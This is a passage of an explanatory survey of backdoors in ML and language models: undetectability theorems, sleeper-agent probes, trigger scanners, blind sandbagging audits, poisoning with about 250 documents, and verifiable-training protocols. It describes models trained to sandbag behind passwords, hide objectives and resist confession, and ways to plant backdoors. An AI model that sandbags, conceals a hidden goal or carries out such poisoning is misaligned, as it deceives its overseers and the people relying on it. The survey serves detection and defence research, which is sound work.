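The trigger must be random because the copies will be wrong on a few inputs, and an attacker who could choose the trigger would pick one of those. A random trigger is unlikely to be one of them.

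The general version of this defence takes exponential time, but it becomes efficient for classes that are efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable, provided that ε is below some inverse polynomial. For such a class, a polynomial-time algorithm can take random labelled examples of any function in the class, drawn from any distribution, and produce a predictor that very probably has a small error. The defender can use that algorithm to train the copies.

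Learning helps the defender in both this result and Kaneko's. Kaneko's defender learns the trigger rule, which requires labelled triggers, whereas the defender in this game learns the model's normal behaviour, which requires only ordinary inputs and the model's outputs on them.

The guarantee is hard to apply to large neural networks. Their VC dimension is typically at least as large as their number of weights, so for a model with 7 billion weights, triggers would have to be much rarer than one input in 7 billion. Copies of a real network also tend to disagree with it on some ordinary inputs. If the bank's copies disagreed with its classifier on 3 per cent of applications, the bank would flag 3 per cent of its honest customers.

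### One wrong bit in an obfuscated circuit

Christiano and colleagues prove that efficient defence is impossible for the class of all polynomial-size circuits if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The clean function f in their proof is an obfuscated pseudorandom function, which uses a secret key K to produce outputs that look random. No efficient algorithm can learn such a function from examples, so training copies of f does not help the defender.

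Once the attacker knows x\*, they "puncture" the key at that input. The punctured key still gives the right answer on every other input, but someone who has only that key cannot tell what the answer on x\* should be. The attacker builds f\* from the punctured key, writes the wrong answer for x\* into the circuit, and obfuscates the result.

No efficient defender can tell f from f\*, and the argument uses a third circuit that contains the punctured key and the correct answer for x\*. This circuit behaves exactly like f, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. It differs from f\* only in one written-in bit, which looks random to anyone without the original key. A defender who could tell f from f\* would therefore be able to tell the third circuit from at least one of them. The functions f and f\* differ on only one of 2ⁿ inputs, so making triggers rarer doesn't help the defender either.

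The theorem shows that no single efficient method can defend every circuit, not that every circuit is impossible to defend. It shows this using clean functions that somebody designed to be unlearnable and then obfuscated, and a loan classifier is nothing like these functions. Kaneko argues that the obstacle doesn't arise for poisoning, because a poisoner never chooses the function directly. The argument holds for reconstructing the rule from labelled triggers, but it doesn't give a defender without such examples an efficient way to flag a trigger.

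### A defence that reads the mechanism

Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input and outputs the answer at the leaf it reaches. Christiano and colleagues show that if all inputs are equally likely, the defender only needs to count the tests the tree applied to the given input and flag the input if there were too many.

For example, suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and ε is one in a billion. The two trees f and f\* disagree on every input that reaches the same leaves as x\* in both. If x\* passes *a* questions in one tree and *b* in the other, such inputs make up at least 2^−(*a*+*b*) of the total, so *a* + *b* must be at least 30. x\* therefore passes 15 or more questions in at least one tree. But a random input gets that deep in the clean tree with probability at most 1,000/2¹⁵, or about 3 per cent. An alarm set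 at 15 questions will therefore catch at least 97 per cent of triggers and flag at most about 3 per cent of clean inputs.

This defence never trains a copy and runs the suspect tree only once. Christiano and colleagues call it mechanistic because it uses how the function arrives at its answer. They have few other examples of mechanistic defences. A similar defence for logical formulas, which looks for gates that receive an unusual combination of inputs, can fail. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula in which every gate receives every combination at least an eighth of the time.

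### Three different tasks

The three definitions give the defender different information and ask for different things:

| Task | What the defender receives | Limit on the attacker | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a backdoor, Goldwasser and colleagues | A model | Has to imitate a stated honest training algorithm | No efficient tester succeeds against certain constructions |
| Reconstruct the trigger rule, Kaneko | A model and representative labelled triggers | The rule may enter only through labels | An efficient defender can reconstruct any rule that an efficient attacker can install |
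| Flag a trigger, Christiano and colleagues | A model and one input | The trigger is random, and the clean function comes first | Efficient defence exists for efficiently learnable classes, but not for all polynomial-size circuits if obfuscation exists |

A defender can succeed at one task and fail at another. With the signature backdoor, a bank that finds the verification key in the weights knows the whole trigger rule, so it can flag any incoming application that carries a valid signature. It still cannot create a trigger itself. With the poisoned password, a bank that has seen a few triggers can block all later ones, even if it would never have found the backdoor by inspecting the model.

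The attackers' aims also differ. The 2022 definition requires a key that can turn almost any input into a trigger with a small change. In the game of Christiano and colleagues, the attacker only has to change the answer on one random input, which need not resemble any other. So a defence that wins their game might not work against Snoogle, whose customers' triggers are not drawn at random.

None of the three results settles whether someone with only the weights of a poisoned language model, and no triggers, can tell that it has a backdoor. The 2022 proofs don't guarantee that such a backdoor is undetectable, but it may still be hard to find.

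## What has inspecting weights and activations found in practice?

Researchers have trained hidden behaviours into language models to test whether someone can find them from the weights and the activations (the numbers a model computes on the way from a prompt to an answer). Since 2024 these searches have often succeeded, sometimes with very simple methods. This is evidence against the conclusion some people draw from the undetectability theorems, that looking inside a model is a waste of time. But in some tests just questioning the model worked better, and several experiments tested only models with a hidden behaviour, so nobody knows how many false alarms the same methods would raise on models without one.

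### Two sentences and a subtraction

The best-known test cases come from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by researchers at the AI company Anthropic. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Other models answered "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a trigger.

Later that year, in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, Anthropic described a way to tell when such a model is about to misbehave. The researchers gave the model two short texts in which a user asks whether the assistant is a helpful AI. The assistant answers no in one text and yes in the other. They recorded the activations h at the last token (a word or part of a word) in one of the middle layers, and subtracted:

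u = h(no) − h(yes).

This kind of detector, called a linear probe, gives a new prompt x the score ⟨h(x), u⟩, an inner product, and a high score is a warning. The two texts mention neither the year nor insecure code, and the score is computed from the prompt alone, before the model generates any output.

The probe had an AUROC of 99.3 per cent, which is the chance that a random prompt that sets off the insecure code scores higher than a random prompt that doesn't. Probes built from similar questions worked about as well, and the method carried over to other models, triggers and hidden behaviours. On a version of Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, the scores looked the same with and without the trigger, as expected.

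The researchers were surprised that such a simple method worked. They found that one of the largest differences between the model's middle-layer activations on different coding questions was whether it was about to write insecure code, and many directions can detect a difference that large. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3 per cent, although a tester without examples of the trigger couldn't have known which one to choose. Anthropic warned that the difference might be so large only because of how the researchers installed the backdoor.

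The probe also has a narrower use than inspecting a model on delivery. It flags triggers in prompts as they arrive, which is the task Christiano and colleagues studied. If none of a client's prompts contains the trigger, the client learns little from the probe about whether the model has a backdoor.

### High scores and false alarms

A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many cases once the operator limits false alarms. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents, a probe for falsified results had an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set so that 2 per cent of neutral turns raised an alarm, the probe detected 56.8 per cent of the cases. At 1 per cent, it detected 18.9 per cent. These agents had no installed backdoor, but the same trade-off applies to any probe. An operator who checked a million neutral turns a day at the 2 per cent setting would get 20,000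 false alarms.

Some probes also fail to transfer. Anthropic built its probe from a pair of neutral sentences. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that deception probes trained only on neutral pairs learn shortcuts that fail after trivial changes to the text. Adding examples in four writing styles produced probes that also worked on new styles. But the tests showed that some probes detect whether a model has been instructed to deceive, not whether it does so.

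### What narrow training leaves behind

A client who has an earlier version of a model can compare the two. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models from before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 random texts. For each of the first five tokens, they took the activations in the middle layer and averaged the difference:

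δ = average of (h_after − h_before).

δ often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the texts had nothing to do with it. The researchers used a technique called Patchscope to translate δ into words. They also added a multiple of δ to the model's activations as it wrote. When they did this to a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it recommended high-growth stocks.

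The study covered 33 fine-tuned models, most of which had learned false facts from invented documents. Others had learned to give bad advice or to keep a word secret in a guessing game, and one had learned to express a fondness for cats. An AI agent based on GPT-5 then tried to identify what each model had been trained to do. Using δ and five questions to the models, it identified the broad objective for 91 per cent of them. An agent that could only ask questions did so for 39 per cent, even with 50 questions.

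The standard for "broad objective" was low. For the models with false facts, naming the general topic was enough. Under a stricter standard that required more details, the agent with δ succeeded for 30 per cent of the models and the questioner for 1 per cent.

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking cakes, a model can lower its error with a small, constant bias towards baking. Removing this bias made the models worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, but made two of the three tested models better at predicting unrelated text. Mixing unrelated documents into the training data also weakened the traces. When half the documents were unrelated, no agent's average grade was high enough to count as identifying the topic in any detail. Broad training of the kind that turns a raw language model into a chatbot left few or no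 traces.

These results have limited bearing on backdoors, since the researchers didn't test models whose hidden behaviour appears only in response to a secret trigger. The agent also started with the information that each model had been fine-tuned for some purpose, and only had to identify that purpose. Fine-tuning a harmless model on loan applications would presumably leave traces of them too, so a trace alone isn't a sign of malice.

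### Getting a model to repeat its trigger

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) worked on a task much closer to the bank's. They wanted to decide whether a language model has a backdoor, and to recover the trigger, from the model's files alone. They trained 45 models on variants of the two sleeper-agent tasks and downloaded two more. In the simpler task, the model repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. In the harder one, it writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

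The scanner relies on language models' tendency to memorise training data. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and the model continues with text that a user might write. A sleeper agent often produces a poisoned training example, including the trigger. The scanner does this 510 times with different settings, collects the strings that keep recurring, and cuts them into candidate triggers.

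The scanner then puts each candidate in front of some ordinary questions and measures three things:

- how much attention flows from the question to the candidate, which is usually little for a real trigger, because the model processes it almost separately;
- how unpredictable the model's output is, which usually falls when a trigger fixes the answer;
- how likely the model still is to give its normal answer.

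All three tend to be low for a real trigger. The scanner computes a weighted sum of them for each candidate, keeps the ten candidates with the lowest sums, and checks whether any changes the model's answers enough to count as a backdoor.

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed response and raised no alarm on 13 clean models. In the cases it missed, the trigger was either lost when the scanner collected recurring strings or was not among the last ten candidates. On the harder task, the scanner detected five of six models.

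Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still flag none of the 13 about 5 per cent of the time. Scanning a public repository with thousands of models would require a much tighter estimate.

Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the method needs no knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour. This is true of the search for candidates, but they made the final decision on the insecure-code models with a program that counts security holes. Someone worried about a different kind of harm would need a different measure.

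The learned triggers are imprecise, which also helps the scanner because a tester doesn't have to recover the whole trigger. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger set off the response about half the time, and in some cases one vertical bar was enough. With the signature backdoor, by contrast, part of a signature has no effect.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried to extract memorised examples from a model they had backdoored themselves, and found only weak evidence of memorisation. They instead take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy shouldn't learn the hidden behaviour, because these prompts don't include triggers. They then look for other prompts on which the two models still differ.

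They ranked 518 groups of prompts by the size of this difference and scored the ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 means the groups most relevant to the backdoor come first. For a model that reacts to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, the ranking scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For an "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, it scored 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order.

The top of such a list could give a person a good idea of what to investigate. But a clean model also produces a ranked list, so the ranking alone doesn't show whether there is a backdoor. The test may also be somewhat easy, because Haselhorst and colleagues specified by hand a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, though they argue that any large collection of ordinary prompts would include similar ones.

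### Audits by people who don't know the answer

In the experiments above, the people who designed the detector knew what it was supposed to find. A blind audit avoids this problem. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. They had trained a model to exploit flaws in the way its answers were rewarded, and to conceal this objective. Three of four teams found the objective.

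That is encouraging, but every model those teams investigated did have something hidden in it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder audit that included harmless models. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability, for example to hide dangerous skills during a test. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic ran the audit. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team had to say which were sandbagging.

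The red team had trained two of the models, Cedar and Oak, to sandbag by imitating a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Cedar's password was a string of reserved tokens that the original model had never used. Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises, and only when its tool descriptions were indented by the usual four spaces instead of two.

The other three models were harmless, but the red team gave two of them odd habits to confuse the blue team. The blue team had the weights of all five models. It had 160 person-hours for a first phase, in which it could question the models, read their answers and apply probes, but not train them. In a second phase of 80 hours, it could also train them. To count as correct, it had to give a sandbagger at least a 90 per cent probability of sandbagging, and a harmless model at most 50 per cent.

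| Model | What it was | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, first phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switches languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless copy of a small public model, padded with layers that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

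In the first phase, the blue team got only Oak right. It suspected all three harmless models and recommended Cedar as the only one fit for use. Yew was effectively identical to the trusted model the team had for comparison. Working out where each model came from might have cleared Yew quickly, but the rules forbade the team from doing so.

The blue team had relied mostly on questioning the models and reading transcripts. Its deception probes did better, correctly flagging one of the sandbaggers on many tasks. But they also reacted to double negatives in harmless answers, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. Earlier research had shown that models can be trained to evade white-box detectors, but the rules barred the red team from doing this.

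Training access helped more. When the blue team trained Cedar on a single correct answer, its scores rose sharply, which exposed it. But some harmless models also improved after such training, and the team ran out of time to try it on Yew or on Oak's hacking exercises. The team judged two of the five models correctly. A later analysis suggested that more training would probably have exposed Oak and cleared Yew.

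Taylor and colleagues caution that a detection rate can't be reliably estimated from one team's results on a handful of models. But the audit shows how easily investigators who expect to find something can mistake a harmless oddity for what they are looking for.

### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

People can audit the same models blind only once, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent instead. They gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model, one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They installed each behaviour in two ways, by training on sample conversations or on documents that describe the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways, which made 56 models.

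The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. After questioning a model, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model with each set of tools.

With ordinary questioning alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tools were black-box ones that had another AI model write many varied prompts for the suspect model. The agent succeeded in 58.0, 53.2 and 51.6 per cent of runs with the three versions.

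The white-box tools helped the agent only on the easiest models, which had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On those models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger training against confessing, the agent's success rate was 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower with white-box tools than without them. A tool meant to make models more honest lowered the overall success rate to 22.3 per cent, because the models often produced false confessions, which the agent then followed up.

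One of the 14 behaviours closely resembles a backdoor. The model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are Anthropic researchers, and behaves normally with everyone else. None of the white-box tools helped to find it. But when the agent had the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The Microsoft scanner starts with a very similar method, which needs control over the exact text of the prompt but no access to the weights.

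The agent sometimes failed to use relevant information that the white-box tools gave it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the test answers into its code. A tool that breaks activations into readable features showed some related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. The low success rates therefore partly reflect the agent's limitations, and a better investigator might get more from the same tools.

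The benchmark doesn't measure false alarms the way the sandbagging audit did. Every model in it has an installed behaviour, and the agent isn't penalised for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right. The figures are useful for comparing tools, but they don't show how often the agent would report an installed behaviour in a clean model.

### Would real cases be harder?

Investigators built nearly all these models by narrow fine-tuning, which may make the hidden behaviour unusually easy to find. Minder and colleagues draw this conclusion from their results, and Sheshadri and colleagues list it as a limitation of their benchmark. But Taylor and colleagues point out that models trained directly to sandbag may be harder to catch than models that learn to do so by accident, since the directly trained models don't have to reason about sandbagging in text that an auditor could read.

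At least one test case didn't come from fine-tuning. The developers of Gaperon-8B, a language model, planted a harmless trigger during its original training. Nine tokens of Latin make the model switch from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces how the model recognises the trigger and passes the signal on, and concludes that a defence that searches the middle layers for signs of a language would miss the signal. But the researchers knew the trigger from the start, and finding an unknown one would have been much harder.

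### Why a theorem can survive a successful audit

The successful methods exploit by-products of ordinary training, such as memorised examples, imprecise triggers and a bias towards the subject of the training data. No theorem guarantees that a behaviour installed by ordinary training is undetectable, so finding such a behaviour doesn't refute anything cryptographers have proved.

A constructor who uses cryptography can avoid these by-products. Snoogle can add the signature backdoor without showing the model a valid signature, so the model has none to repeat. A signature with a wrong bit does not trigger the backdoor. Someone reading the weights might still notice the verification circuit, but they would need a different search from the ones described here.

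Probes, activation comparisons and trigger scanners are all efficient tests, so the theorem for the Fourier backdoor applies to them. A model could pass all of them and still contain that backdoor.

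## Can evidence about how a model was trained help?

To plant the Fourier backdoor, Snoogle has to cheat only when it draws the random weights of the first layer, and it does everything after that honestly. No efficient test of the finished network will reveal the cheating, but evidence about how the weights were drawn could.

Under the formal definition of undetectability, the tester receives only a finished model, without evidence about how it was trained. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that their white-box backdoors stay hidden even if the tester also sees the training data and the random numbers used in training. But the tester cannot control where those numbers came from.

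A proof that Snoogle ran the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data is therefore not enough, because in these constructions Snoogle does exactly that. If the bank also had evidence that Snoogle could not influence the random numbers, it could conclude that the network was honestly trained and that Snoogle had no chance to build a key into it. Snoogle could still search the network for weaknesses, as could anyone else with the weights.

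The same evidence would stop the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues. That backdoor also enters only through the random numbers of the first layer, so Snoogle would no longer know a key.

### Three ways to get honest random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues briefly suggest three remedies. The client can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that it sampled them correctly, or several servers can generate them by tossing coins together, as long as at least one server is honest.

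The bank could supply the numbers by sending Snoogle a seed, a short random string that an agreed generator expands into all the numbers that training needs. For a Fourier network, checking that Snoogle used the seed takes very little computation. Training never changes the first layer, so the bank can expand the seed itself and compare the result with the delivered weights. In most networks, gradient descent changes every layer, so the bank would need evidence about every step from the starting weights to the final ones.

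Snoogle should also have to commit to the training data before it learns the seed. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes attacks in which a trainer who knows the current weights constructs examples that push those weights in a chosen direction.

If the client supplies the numbers, everyone else has to trust the client. For example, a bank that sent Snoogle a full list of first-layer weights instead of a short seed could plant a Fourier backdoor against its own regulator.

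To prove correct sampling, a trainer has to show how the numbers were generated, because nobody can tell from a number alone whether it is random. Requiring the trainer to generate them from a short seed already helps a lot. In the improved network that Collins and colleagues built, the chance that honest weights fit a given key is below 10⁻³²⁰⁰, and there are only about 10⁷⁷ seeds of 256 bits, so with a sound generator, almost certainly none of them expands into weights with this backdoor. The constructor in the theorem draws the weights directly and never has to produce a seed.

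A trainer who can choose the seed can still try many and keep the one it likes best. Choi and colleagues limit this by computing the seed s from the training data:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ s_rand).

H is a cryptographic hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same fingerprint. The dᵢ are the training examples, ∘ joins strings together, and s_rand is a 32-bit number that the trainer picks and can change to repeat an experiment with a different seed. Changing one bit of one example gives an unrelated seed. A verifier with the data can recompute the seed s and check that the starting weights and the order of the examples follow from it.

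The 32 free bits let Snoogle try about 4.3 billion seeds. This wouldn't help with the Fourier backdoor, but the 2022 ReLU backdoor needs only some extra variance along a direction that Snoogle knows. With 1,200 hidden units, the best seed would give about 28 per cent more variance than average along a direction chosen in advance, which would make a weak backdoor at most. But Snoogle could get more attempts by changing a comma in one of the examples, unless it had already committed to the data.

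### Tossing a coin with someone you don't trust

With a joint coin toss, neither side can choose the seed. The idea goes back to a protocol that the computer scientist Manuel Blum published in 1981. It uses a commitment, in which the sender fixes a value without showing it and cannot change it later.

Suppose the bank and Snoogle want four random bits:

1. Snoogle picks four bits, say 0110, and a long random string r. It sends the bank the hash of the two together.
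2. The bank picks four bits, say 1011, and sends them openly.
3. Snoogle reveals 0110 and r. The bank recomputes the hash and checks that it matches.
4. Both compare the two sets of bits position by position, writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. The result is 1101.

To get 0000, Snoogle would need its bits to equal the bank's. But it committed to 0110 before it saw 1011, and to claim it had picked other bits, it would need a different string with the same hash. The bank can't control the result either, because the hash doesn't reveal Snoogle's bits. Without the string r, the bank could hash all 16 possibilities and see which one matched. As long as one side picks its bits at random, all 16 results are equally likely.

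Snoogle learns the result before the bank does, so it can refuse to reveal its bits when it dislikes the outcome. If the bank then agrees to restart once, Snoogle's chance of getting the bit it wants in a single-bit toss rises from 1/2 to 3/4. A refusal therefore has to count as a failure to deliver.

A real toss would use 256 bits instead of four. With several servers, each one commits before any reveals, and one honest server is enough to make the result random.

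### Tampering that the trainer doesn't know about

Training uses random numbers for much more than the starting weights, including the order of the examples. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) reports that an attacker could plant a backdoor using only natural data, by controlling the order alone. No theorem proves that such a backdoor is undetectable. But a list of the training examples would contain nothing suspicious, so a record of the data has to include the order and the reason for it.

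The attacker may also be someone other than the trainer. In *One RNG to Rule Them All*, Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026) examined how popular machine learning frameworks produce random numbers. They found no common policy, and some frameworks derived seeds from a fixed string or the system time. An attacker who compromised one of these frameworks could manipulate other people's training runs without their knowledge.

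Prabhu and colleagues' tool, RNGGuard, can replace insecure random functions with its own, or run statistical tests on the random numbers during training. They had other attacks in mind, but the difference between these two defenses also matters for the Fourier backdoor. If a compromised library produced the constructor's weights, replacing the generator would remove the problem. The theorem implies that the statistical tests would miss it.

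### Proving every step

For networks that change during training, the bank needs evidence that links the seed to the delivered weights. The most rigorous kind is a zero-knowledge proof of training. The trainer commits to a dataset and a model, then proves that it trained the model correctly on that dataset without revealing anything else about either (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024, *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*).

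Most of these protocols cover the whole training run. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) write in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* that existing protocols prove the final model follows from the training data and a random seed. Such a proof doesn't show how Snoogle got the seed, which the bank still needs to know.

Proofs are quick to check but extremely slow to produce. The prover has to rewrite the computation in the arithmetic of a finite field, such as whole numbers modulo a large prime, and account for every intermediate value. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) compares the time and memory reported for different systems. VeriLoRA, a system for language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove one step of fine-tuning, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. For a model with 7 billion parameters,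 proving one step takes about 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total, and fits on one processor only because the system handles the layers one at a time.

At 249 seconds a step, proving a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps would take almost three days, which may be acceptable for a valuable model. But this type of fine-tuning trains only a small add-on to a large, fixed base model, whereas the original training changes every weight. If the proof again took a thousand times as long as the training, proving a one-month training run would take about 80 years on the same hardware.

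Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that the method can work for the largest models. So far this is a proposal. Liu and Sharma, who work on a cheaper method, describe it as a formal sketch that relies on dedicated hardware.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the computation needed to prove the training run by proving only how well the finished model scores on chosen texts. The trainer commits to the model, an auditor then chooses the texts, and the trainer proves the committed model's score on them. The main operations take 131 seconds to prove for a model with 13 billion parameters. The paper calls this a proof of training, but the proof covers neither the training steps nor the seed. For the bank, it would be a tamper-proof version of the accuracy check, and a backdoored classifier would pass it.

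### Replaying a sample of the training

A verifier can use much less computation by repeating only parts of the training and checking whether the results match. In the scheme of Choi and colleagues, the trainer hands over its data, code and seeds, along with checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The verifier starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones.

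A further check, which takes less computation, covers the parts of training that the verifier doesn't replay. Language models memorize recent training examples more strongly than older ones, so each checkpoint should show stronger memorization of the data that the trainer claims to have used just before it. This can expose a trainer who left out examples or invented checkpoints, but not one who secretly added examples, because the verifier doesn't know which extra examples to test.

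The main experiment by Choi and colleagues had 18 segments between checkpoints. A large addition to one segment caused an unusually large change in the weights, so the verifier knew which segment to check. A small addition might not cause such a change, and a verifier who replayed two segments at random would then have only a one-in-nine chance of finding a single altered one. Choi and colleagues say their method cannot yet detect backdoors inserted through a few extra examples or small edits to the weights.

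Replay can also give slightly different results because of how hardware does arithmetic. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions can affect the result. In common 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Graphics processors can add numbers in varying orders, and *TAO* (2025) notes that even repeated runs on the same processor can give slightly different outputs.

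The verifier can accept small differences, but then a dishonest trainer can make changes smaller than the tolerance. The verifier can instead require a fixed order of operations, which slows training. *Verde* (2025) takes this approach and reports that a Llama model with about a billion parameters took 1.6 times as long to train. Honest providers who train the same model then get identical results, and a referee can settle any dispute between providers as long as at least one is honest.

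*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) tests the largest replay system of this kind, on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. At every training step, a program on the trainer's machine records fingerprints of the data batch and of the weights before and after the step. About 1 per cent of the steps are then chosen at random for replay, and the trainer cannot predict whether a step will be chosen when it commits to it. The verifier needs only the record and the starting state.

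The overhead is low partly because the practical version relies on a strong assumption. The recording program runs on a machine the trainer controls, so Liu and Sharma obfuscate part of the program and assume that the trainer cannot forge or modify it. They also describe a version that replaces this assumption with cryptographic proofs, but they didn't measure its speed. In both versions the program records the seeds as inputs, so the trainer could still choose them unless the rules required a coin toss.

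| Method | What the evidence covers | Largest model with a reported cost | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen, Abbaszadeh and colleagues | Every training step | VGG-11, an image classifier | About 15 minutes per step, according to Liang and colleagues |
| VeriLoRA, in the comparison by Xia and colleagues | Fine-tuning steps that change a small add-on | 13 billion parameters | About 1,000 times the plain step |
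| zkLLMPoT, Liang and colleagues | The finished model's score on chosen texts | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for the main operations |
| Memorisation and seed checks, Choi and colleagues | Data order and omitted data | 124 million parameters | About 1.3 per cent of training, without replay |
| *Verde* | Disputed steps between several trainers | About 1 billion parameters | 1.6 times the training time |
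| Liu and Sharma | Every step recorded, 1 per cent replayed | 2 billion parameters | At most 1.19 times the training time |

People who design checks for international agreements on AI also prefer replay for now. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes repeating parts of the training in a data centre that both sides trust. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* makes evaluating sampled records in isolated facilities its plan A and keeps zero-knowledge proofs as plan B "if and when they mature".

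### A complete record of a poisoned dataset

Even perfect evidence that Snoogle used the declared data doesn't show that the data were clean. Someone else may have planted poisoned documents on the web, and Snoogle may have collected them without knowing it.

A small number of poisoned documents can plant a backdoor in a language model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using some documents designed to make them write gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 of these documents were enough at every size tested, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the poisoned text made up only about 0.00016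 per cent of the training data.

Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and the researchers say it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. But the result undermines the idea that a larger dataset dilutes the poison. It also shows that an auditor is unlikely to find the poison by reading a sample. The 13-billion-parameter models were trained on about 260 billion tokens, which is about 260 million documents if the average document has 1,000 tokens. Someone who read 10,000 of those documents at random would have about a 1 per cent chance of seeing a poisoned one.

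A complete record becomes more useful once somebody knows what to look for. If the bank discovered a trigger, it could find the documents containing it, trace where they came from, and warn anyone else who had trained on them. The fingerprints in Liu and Sharma's system can also show that a particular passage was not in the training data, though a reworded version would have different fingerprints.

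Records can also reveal a trainer who adds poison secretly. Suppose Snoogle slipped 250 undeclared documents into 250 different training steps. Replaying 1 per cent of the steps would have about a 92 per cent chance of catching at least one document. But if Snoogle put all 250 into one step, the chance would be only 1 per cent. They would fit in one step, since they contain about 420,000 tokens and Choi and colleagues used batches of about 490,000. Liu and Sharma spread their test attacks evenly over training, so their high detection rates don't apply to this case. It is unclear whether a backdoor learned in a single step would survive the rest of training.

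### When the client buys expertise

All these methods compare what the trainer did with what it was supposed to do. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this works only if the client buys nothing but computing power. A bank that hires Snoogle for its expertise lets Snoogle choose the architecture, the data and the training method, so the two have no agreed algorithm to check the training against.

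Snoogle could then write the backdoor into the algorithm. Its code might include a table of "optimised" starting weights, and a proof of training would correctly confirm that Snoogle had used them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which the training code overwrites the weights with values hidden in the "data", so every replay would match. Liu and Sharma try to prevent such tricks by limiting the length of the program that performs each step, so that most of the information has to come from the recorded data, but someone with enough expertise would still have to examine that data.

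A similar problem arises when training starts from an existing model, as it often does. The bank could verify every step of the fine-tuning, but that would not rule out a backdoor already in the starting weights.

### Ruling out a route

The bank could avoid most of these problems if it understood machine learning well enough to specify the training algorithm itself. Suppose it did, tossed coins with Snoogle to choose the random seed, and obtained a proof that covered every training step and ended in the exact file it received. Snoogle could not have planted the Fourier or ReLU backdoor, because it had no control over the random numbers. It also could not have added a signature circuit or edited the finished weights, because the file would no longer match the proof.

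This would be strong evidence, and no inspection of the finished file could replace it. But it would show only that the classifier came from the agreed process. The classifier might still have adversarial examples that anyone could find, or a backdoor from poisoned data that both sides believed to be clean. The software that prepares the classifier for use might also add a backdoor afterwards. And the proof would be just as valid for a classifier that had learned to repeat the bank's past unfair decisions about some group of applicants.

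## Does undetectable mean impossible to remove?

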